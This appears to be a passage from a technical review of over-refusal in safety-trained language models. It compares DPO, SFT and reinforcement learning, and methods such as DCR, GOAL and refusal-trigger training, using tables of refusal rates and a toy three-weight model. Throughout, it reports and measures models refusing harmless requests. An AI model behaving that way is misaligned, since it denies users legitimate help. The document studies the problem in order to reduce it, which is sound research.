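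Pan and colleagues got much smaller improvements. They looked for harmless prompts near the boundary where a model starts to refuse, using the model's hidden state after it has read the prompt. They first computed a direction $v$, of length 1, from the average hidden state of harmful prompts to that of harmless prompts that models often refuse. Each candidate prompt $x$ then got a score:

$$\frac{(h(x) - h_0) \cdot v}{\|h(x) - h_0\|}$$

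Here $h(x)$ is the candidate's hidden state, reduced to a few dimensions, and $h_0$ is that of a harmful prompt. The score is the cosine of the angle between the step from $h_0$ to $h(x)$ and the direction towards the harmless prompts that models refuse. It equals 1 when the two directions are the same.

They selected 2,400 high-scoring prompts for DPO, with GPT-4o's response as chosen and the model's own as rejected. For comparison, they ran DPO with randomly selected prompts. The table gives benign refusal rates in percent on OR-Bench's hard subset and on MORBench, their own set of 8,400 harmless prompts in seven languages:

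| Model and test | Before DPO | DPO on random prompts | DPO on boundary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, MORBench | 32.6 | 32.3 | 31.8 |
| Llama 2, OR-Bench | 76.5 | 75.1 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5, MORBench | 25.4 | 24.7 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5, OR-Bench | 52.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 |

Training on boundary prompts reduced over-refusal by less than three percentage points, about twice as much as training on random prompts. POROver may have worked so much better because Karaman and colleagues used only prompts that the model had refused, whereas Pan and colleagues describe no such filter. If Pan and colleagues' models refused the training prompts about as often as the MORBench ones, most of their pairs compared two answers, so those pairs did nothing to discourage refusal. Karaman and colleagues also trained for up to ten epochs and picked the checkpoint with the best balance of safety and over-refusal,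 while Pan and colleagues used a software package's default settings.

Pan and colleagues conclude that their method preserves safety, but their DPO results cover only harmless prompts. Those results don't show whether this small improvement made the model less safe.

### Comparisons with SFT and reinforcement learning

Training on pairs that favour refusal doesn't necessarily increase over-refusal. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on harmful prompts in Hausa, a West African language, first with SFT on safe responses, then with DPO using those responses as chosen. On 200 ordinary Hausa prompts, the refusal rate was 9.6% before training, 40.5% after SFT on 3,000 human-corrected examples, and 11.0% after DPO. Adding 7,000 machine-translated examples lowered the rate after SFT to 24.5%, and the rate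 after DPO was again 11.0%.

But DPO seems to have done this mostly by undoing the SFT. The judge rated 96% of the untrained model's refusals as poor Hausa. SFT on the human-corrected examples reduced this to 68%, but DPO raised it back to about 95%. The model's helpfulness score also returned to its original level. All versions refused 100% of harmful prompts, even the untrained one, which often failed to engage with the prompt. The harmful refusal rate therefore can't show whether DPO made the model better at recognising danger.

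Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct comparison in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. They gave Qwen2.5 1.5B a short round of SFT on reasoning about harmful prompts, then continued with DPO, reinforcement learning or more SFT, using the same prompts and a similar amount of computation for each. For DPO, they ranked eight responses per prompt with the same reward as in reinforcement learning, made four pairs, and added an SFT term to the loss. They repeated each method with harmful prompts making up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the data.

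The methods were compared on how well each model resisted four kinds of attack and how many harmless XSTest prompts it answered. Reinforcement learning with reasoning gave the best trade-off between the two. With reinforcement learning, a larger share of harmful prompts in the training data made the model safer but more likely to refuse. Changing the mixture had little effect on safety with SFT and DPO, so developers had less control over the balance.

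With reinforcement learning, the model generated new responses throughout training, while the DPO pairs stayed fixed, which could explain part of reinforcement learning's advantage. But when reinforcement learning used only harmful prompts and rewarded safety, the model stopped reasoning properly and refused harmless requests too. Adding harmless prompts with a separate reward for helpfulness prevented this, and including borderline prompts reduced refusals further without making the model less safe. The study tested only one small model, so larger models might respond differently.

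DPO can also leave a model with severe over-refusal. In *When Do Model Internals Help* (2026), Qwen2.5 1.5B had an over-refusal rate of 69.2% after DPO on safety pairs, compared with 50.0% for CAA, a method that steers the model's internal activations. Fine-tuning on harmless data lowered the rate to 32.4% for DPO and 28.8% for CAA, but the DPO model's GSM8K score fell from 62.5% to 36.5%. On Llama 3.1 8B, DPO gave better results with 5,406 filtered pairs than with the larger original dataset.

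### Why the starting model matters

A model's refusal rates before DPO don't predict whether it will refuse more or fewer harmless requests afterwards, even when the training pairs are the same. In the Arabic study, after SFT, Llama refused 22.0% of harmless prompts and Qwen 3B refused 22.6%, while both refused 92.8% of harmful prompts. After DPO with V2 pairs, Llama refused 31.3% of harmless prompts and Qwen 3B refused 17.9%. Some other difference between the models must have determined the direction of the change, such as how they represent the prompts or what they learned in earlier training.

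*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) provides evidence that DPO's effect on refusals depends on earlier training. It compared two versions of a model, one that saw web text at the end of pretraining and one that saw safety data. Both then went through matched SFT, followed by DPO on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. DPO lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 9.1 percentage points in the web version and 6.8 in the safety version, averaged over three seeds. With a lower learning rate, the two versions ended up with similar refusal rates, so the effect of pretraining also depends on the DPO settings.

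These pairs were about general preferences, yet they made both models refuse fewer harmful requests. Likelihood displacement can have the same effect when both responses in a pair are refusals. POROver reduced over-refusal most consistently. It used each model's own refusals of harmless prompts as the rejected responses, and included harmful prompts to preserve safety. The Arabic V2 pairs also ranked answers above refusals, but they didn't target prompts that each model was refusing, and the result depended on the model. Developers can't infer the effect of DPO from the labels alone, and have to measure refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests on the model they are training.

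## Why does refusal spread from harmful to harmless requests?

Refusal can spread from harmful to harmless requests when the training pairs contain no case in which refusing is wrong, because the model processes both kinds of request with the same parameters. If every chosen response is a refusal, a model can lower the DPO loss just as well by refusing every request as by refusing only harmful ones.

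### A model with three weights

Suppose a model can only refuse or answer, and its log-odds of refusing are the sum of up to three weights. The first applies to every prompt, the second applies if the prompt contains an alarming word, and the third applies if the user has harmful intent. All three apply to "How do I commit fraud?", the first two apply to "What is fraud?", and only the first applies to a question about boiling eggs.

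For a harmful prompt, all three weights contribute equally to the log-odds, so the DPO gradient is the same for each. One update towards refusal therefore adds the same amount, $c$, to every weight. The log-odds of refusing rise by $3c$ for harmful prompts, but also by $2c$ for harmless prompts with the word and by $c$ for ordinary ones. Adding an equal number of pairs that prefer an answer to a refusal cancels some of these changes:

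| Training pairs | Constant | Word | Intent | Harmful prompts | Harmless with the word | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful prompts | +c | +c | +c | +3c | +2c | +c |
| Plus answers to ordinary prompts | 0 | +c | +c | +2c | +c | 0 |
| Plus answers to harmless prompts with the word | 0 | 0 | +c | +c | 0 | 0 |

(Each of the last two rows adds its pairs to the first row's.)

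If the baseline weight starts at −5, the word weight at 2 and the intent weight at 3, the model refuses 50% of harmful prompts, 5% of harmless prompts with the word and 0.7% of ordinary ones. Training on refusals until each weight has risen by 2 raises these rates to 99.8%, 73% and 5%. Raising only the intent weight, by 6, would also bring refusals of harmful prompts to 99.8%, but would leave the other two rates at 5% and 0.7%.

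The matched pairs slow down learning, since each update raises the log-odds of refusal for harmful prompts by $c$ instead of $3c$. The cancellation is exact only at first. As the margins on harmful pairs grow, their gradient weights shrink, and the harmless pairs start to make the model less likely to refuse harmless prompts than it was originally.

This example assumes three equally strong features, which a real model doesn't have. If the model represented intent three times as strongly, an update would raise the log-odds by $11c$ for harmful prompts but still by only $2c$ for harmless prompts containing the word. How far refusal spreads therefore depends on how much of the model's internal processing the two kinds of prompt share.

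### Gradient similarity

In a real model, similar gradients play the role of these shared features. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* uses the term $\mathcal{K}$ from the learning-dynamics formula to measure how strongly training on harmful prompts affects responses to harmless ones. The measurement covers only the first token of each response, since that token largely determines whether a model refuses.

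Researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3 8B on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful prompts. During training, they compared 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that looked harmful, and 25 ordinary prompts. The similarity between the first two groups was high throughout, and refusals of both rose together. In one model, the probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10%.

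The measure shows how strongly training on one prompt affects another, but not whether refusal becomes more or less likely. It may also partly reflect the size of a prompt's gradients, because harmless prompts that looked harmful were more similar to ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts were to one another.

The researchers added a stage before SFT, called Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR), to reduce the gradient similarity. It uses 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones, without responses. The training makes the model's hidden states at a middle layer more alike within each group and less alike between the groups, and leaves the later layers unchanged. They prove, under some assumptions, that separating the hidden states lowers an upper limit on the gradient similarity.

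The table gives refusal rates on harmless OR-Bench prompts, in percent, and the share of responses to harmful prompts that a classifier judged safe:

| Model | SFT | SFT with the XSTest prompts added | DCR, then SFT | Safe responses, SFT and DCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 31 | 17 | 72 and 81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66 | 47 | 29 | 95 and 94 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41 | 41 | 15 | 93 and 91 |

DCR reduced over-refusal on prompts from outside its training data, with little or no loss of safety. Adding the same 250 harmless prompts to SFT helped much less. That doesn't rule out the remedy in the three-weight example, because those prompts were outnumbered by 1,000 refusals and the researchers hadn't matched them to the harmful prompts. DCR also lowered Llama's score on OpenBookQA, a science quiz, from 45% to 39%, and for both larger models a judge preferred the ordinary SFT version's answers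 54% of the time.

The gradient similarity fell after DCR, as intended, but the harmless test prompts came from XSTest, which DCR had trained on. It's therefore unclear how much the similarity fell for new prompts.

### Refusal triggers

Xue and colleagues looked for the parts of harmful prompts that a model wrongly links to refusal. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training prompt while changing as little else as possible. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one legally and retrieve documents. They call the harmless parts that remain "refusal triggers".

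They then trained a version of Llama 3 8B that its developers had modified to refuse less. Before training, it refused 3.6% of the triggers. After SFT on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When refusals had only a fifth of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71% of the triggers, along with 45% of loose paraphrases that dropped several details. Refusal therefore spread most to prompts that closely resembled the training data, as the three-weight example suggests.

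A separate test on Llama 2 gave a similar result. The harmless user prompts that the model refused after training had hidden states closer to those of the triggers than the harmless prompts it answered did.

To fix this, the researchers paired the triggers with helpful answers and used the pairs as the harmless part of the training data. For comparison, they used Alpaca, a much larger set of ordinary instructions. The table shows the percentage of prompts that Llama 3 refused in three harmless sets. Koala contains ordinary user requests. The last column shows the share of harmful SORRY-Bench prompts that the model did not refuse.

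| Training | OR-Bench, hard subset | Koala | GSM8K | Harmful prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8 | 5.0 | 0 | 85.7 |
| SFT with Alpaca | 99.9 | 57.2 | 95.8 | 1.4 |
| SFT with triggers | 59.2 | 21.1 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with Alpaca | 98.5 | 6.7 | 0 | 8.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with triggers | 57.1 | 4.4 | 0 | 25.3 |

The triggers greatly reduced over-refusal, but the rate on OR-Bench was still more than three times as high as before training. They also made the model refuse fewer harmful prompts. When the researchers used paraphrases less similar to the harmful prompts, refusals on Koala rose to 55–60%, and the share of harmful prompts the model did not refuse fell to about 4%.

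The SFT run with Alpaca probably exaggerates how far refusal spreads in normal training, because refusing 96% of school mathematics problems is extreme. Refusal spread more selectively in the reinforcement learning run with Alpaca, where the model refused nearly all the hard OR-Bench prompts but hardly any more of the ordinary ones. In the three-weight example, this corresponds to SFT raising both the constant and the word's weight, and reinforcement learning raising mainly the word's weight.

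### The refusal subspace

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, measured the direction of the spread as well as its strength. For a harmless prompt $x'$, they compared the log-probability of a refusal with that of a helpful answer:

$$m(x') = \log \pi(y'_{\text{refuse}} \mid x') - \log \pi(y'_{\text{help}} \mid x')$$

Let $g'_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g'_{\text{help}}$ be the gradients of these two log-probabilities, and $g_{\text{refuse}}$ the average gradient for refusals of harmful prompts. One small SFT step on those refusals, with learning rate $\eta$, changes $m$ by about

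$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\big(g'_{\text{refuse}} - g'_{\text{help}}\big) \cdot g_{\text{refuse}}$$

When a model is trained to refuse a harmful prompt, it also becomes more likely to refuse a harmless one if refusing the harmful prompt is more similar to refusing the harmless prompt than to answering it.

The gradients for refusals of harmful prompts were very similar to one another. Across 200 of these gradients from Llama 2 7B, the ten strongest directions accounted for 78% of the total squared size. Chen and colleagues call the space that these directions span the refusal subspace.

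Part of this concentration comes from the wording of refusals, because stock phrases make the gradients more alike even when the prompts have nothing to do with harm. When the same 200 refusals were attached to ordinary prompts, the ten strongest directions accounted for 57%, compared with 29% for helpful answers to those prompts.

A strict version of the condition for $m$ to rise requires the effect inside the refusal subspace to outweigh any effect outside it. In tests across three models and five training epochs, this held for 70–84% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. The formula's predictions correlated only moderately (0.24 to 0.37) with the actual changes after one full-sized step, so it captures part of what happens in training.

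Reducing the weight of the refusals in the loss would weaken the spread, but it can also make the model less safe. When Chen and colleagues halved the weight, the share of safe responses on one set of harmful prompts dropped from 96% to 86%. Their method, GOAL, keeps the refusals at full weight. When a harmless prompt looks harmful, GOAL removes the part of its update that lies in the refusal subspace.

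An update towards a helpful answer can also make a refusal to the same prompt more likely, because the two responses share some gradient directions. Suppose that along one such direction the helpful answer has a gradient of 1 and the refusal has a gradient of 3. A step of size $\eta$ times the helpful gradient then raises the helpful answer's log-probability by $\eta$ and the refusal's by $3\eta$, so $m$ goes up by $2\eta$. Removing that direction from the update avoids this rise. The corresponding condition held for 70–76% of prompts.

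GOAL also includes a contrastive term like DCR's, applied during SFT. The training data consisted of 200 harmful prompts with refusals, and 200 ordinary and 100 alarming but harmless prompts with helpful answers. The table shows refusal rates on OR-Bench's hard subset, in percent:

| Model | Before training | SFT | DCR | Subspace removal only | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 37.8 | 41.9 | 37.0 | 34.0 | 29.9 |
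| Llama 2 7B | 73.5 | 34.0 | 27.0 | 28.1 | 23.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80.0 | 41.0 | 38.1 | 30.0 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.6 | 14.0 | 15.4 | – | 13.9 |

GOAL refused harmful prompts about as reliably as SFT. Removing a random subspace of the same size increased over-refusal, so the benefit depends on choosing the right directions. On Qwen3, the newest model, GOAL made almost no difference on this test, but refusals on OKTest fell from 3.3% to 1.0%.

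DCR helped less here than in its own paper, possibly because the SFT baseline already included alarming but harmless prompts with helpful answers. In GOAL, too, these examples reduced the preference for refusal more than the correction to the gradients did. Before training, the three older models favoured refusals of such prompts, with an average $m$ of 0.16 to 0.22. SFT brought this down to between −0.08 and −0.09, and subspace removal lowered it by only another 0.03 to 0.06.

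### Reasons without refusal phrases

If stock phrases make refusal gradients more alike, leaving them out should reduce the spread. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested this by splitting refusals into a statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a reason, such as an explanation that counterfeiting is illegal. They fine-tuned four base models with SFT on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful prompts, varying only the responses to the harmful prompts.

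A model trained on reasons alone still declines harmful requests in effect. When asked how to blow up a house, it warned that doing so is illegal and dangerous, and gave no instructions. When asked how to blow up a balloon, it explained how, but the model trained on both statements and reasons refused.

The table gives the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts refused, then the percentage of harmful MaliciousInstruct prompts answered. The judge counted evasive answers to harmless prompts as refusals.

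| Model | Statement and reason | Statement only | Reason only | Reason that names the requested action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61 / 2 | 52 / 2 | 29 / 6 | 20 / 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 51 / 0 | 44 / 1 | 25 / 6 | 17 / 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56 / 3 | 50 / 0 | 32 / 3 | 28 / 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63 / 2 | 69 / 0 | 35 / 3 | 28 / 6 |

Training on reasons alone cut over-refusal by roughly half, and naming the requested action cut it further. Some models answered slightly more of the harmful prompts, but the models trained on reasons alone answered at most 2% of them, as judged by GPT-5.1.

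Over-refusal remained much lower with reasons than with refusal statements even when Kim and Kim shortened each reason to one sentence, about as long as a statement, so length doesn't explain the improvement. Repeating a fixed phrase seems to matter more than what the phrase means. When every reason began with "Thank you for asking!", Llama's over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 29% to 56%, almost as high as with a real refusal statement. Using 15 different refusal statements lowered the rate from 61% to 45%.

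Another experiment closely matches the alarming word in the three-weight example. The researchers chose five words and trained five models, adding a refusal statement only to the responses whose prompts contained one particular word. They then tested each model on 50 harmless prompts per word. The table shows the share of those prompts that the model answered, in percent:

| Word | No refusal statements | Statements added for this word | Statements added for another word |
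|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80 | 70 | 80–86 |
| Kill | 82 | 76 | 80–86 |
| Money | 60 | 36 | 42 |
| Steal | 64 | 52 | 64–70 |
| Shoot | 88 | 72 | 88–90 |

For every word, the model answered the fewest prompts containing it when the refusal statements were paired with that word. About 51 training examples were enough to link a word to refusal. Some of the differences are only a few prompts, and the model also answered fewer "money" prompts when the statements were paired with other words, but the pattern is consistent.

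### How far this carries over to DPO

DCR, GOAL and the experiments on refusal phrases all used SFT. Xue and colleagues used SFT, a variant of it and reinforcement learning. None of them used DPO, so applying their results to preference pairs requires further reasoning.

In the three-weight example, SFT and DPO move the weights in the same direction. The model has only two possible responses, so making a refusal more likely is the same as making an answer less likely. A real model has many possible responses, and DPO also pushes down the rejected one. If the rejected response is a harmful answer whose log-probability has gradient $g_{\text{harm}}$, a DPO step changes $m$ by about

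$$\Delta m \approx \eta\beta w\,\big(g'_{\text{refuse}} - g'_{\text{help}}\big) \cdot \big(g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{harm}}\big)$$

where $w$ is the gradient weight. The part with $g_{\text{refuse}}$ is the same as in SFT, apart from the factor $\beta w$, so what Chen and colleagues found about that part should carry over at least roughly.

DPO adds the term with $g_{\text{harm}}$, which increases over-refusal if a harmful answer has more in common with a helpful answer to the harmless prompt than with a refusal of it. This seems likely, because the harmful and helpful answers might both begin with "Here are the steps" and continue as a numbered list. Lowering the probability of the harmful answer would then lower that of the helpful one too. If the dot product were 3 between any two refusals or any two answers, and 1 between any refusal and any answer, the bracketed terms would be 2 for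 SFT and 4 for DPO. This doesn't mean that DPO causes twice as much over-refusal in practice, because its update also has the factor $\beta w$ and the learning rates differ.

Other features of DPO could limit the spread. Each pair influences training less as its margin grows, and pairs in which both responses are refusals can make the model refuse less often, as happened in the experiment on likelihood displacement. These opposing effects are consistent with the mixed changes in refusal rates that researchers have measured after DPO.

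Adding matched harmless examples should also work well in preference-based fine-tuning. SFT can only make a helpful answer more likely, whereas a pair with a helpful answer as chosen and a refusal as rejected also directly makes the refusal less likely. If stock refusal phrases appear as chosen for harmful prompts and as rejected for harmless ones, the model can't lower the loss on both by making those phrases more likely everywhere, so whether it refuses has to depend on the prompt. POROver's success with such pairs supports this.

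DCR comes before any training on responses, so developers could follow it with DPO instead of SFT. To use GOAL with DPO, developers would need to calculate a new subspace from the gradients of whole pairs. Reasons without refusal phrases could serve as chosen responses, but DPO could still train the model on other differences between them and the rejected answers, such as length or format.

### Replacing DPO with two losses

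Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that the DPO loss is poorly suited to teaching refusal. They first object that the push towards the refusal fades along with the push against the harmful answer. Suppose the harmful answer's log-probability has fallen by 10 and the refusal's has not changed. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value they used, the margin is 5 and the gradient weight is 0.007, so training has almost stopped although the refusal is no more likely than before.

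They also object that the loss doesn't ensure that responses outside the dataset are safe, and these responses may gain the probability that the harmful answer loses.

Their replacement, Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), separates the two pushes. In its basic form, the loss for a harmful prompt is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma(-\beta\, r_l)$$

Here $r_l$ is the harmful answer's log-ratio, which is the change in its log-probability since the start of training. The first term is SFT on the refusal. The second is the unlearning loss from Negative Preference Optimization, which lowers the harmful answer's probability with a weight that shrinks as that probability falls. At the start, the log-probabilities of the refusal and the harmful answer both have a weight of 1 in the gradient. Once the harmful answer's log-probability has fallen by 10, its weight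 is about 0.013, while the refusal's is still 1. In the full method, some examples also place the refusal after the opening words of a harmful answer, which teaches the model to stop partway through.

Zhao and colleagues report that DOOR made Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B much more resistant to attempts to obtain harmful answers. The three-weight example suggests a risk that DOOR also makes models refuse harmless requests, because a push towards refusal that doesn't fade as the margin grows keeps raising the weights that harmful and harmless prompts share.

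DOOR partly counters this with SFT on ordinary Alpaca examples, which get 80% of the total weight. In the three-weight example, ordinary prompts offset only the constant and leave the alarming word's weight unchanged. Matched harmless prompts would address the problem more directly.

A variant called W-DOOR gives extra weight to tokens that are important for refusing, such as "Sorry". It identifies them as tokens to which a safer model, such as one trained with DPO, assigns much higher probability than the reference model does. This is almost the opposite of what Kim and Kim recommend. Their results suggest that emphasising stock phrases could make a model refuse more harmless requests, even if it helps the model refuse harmful ones.
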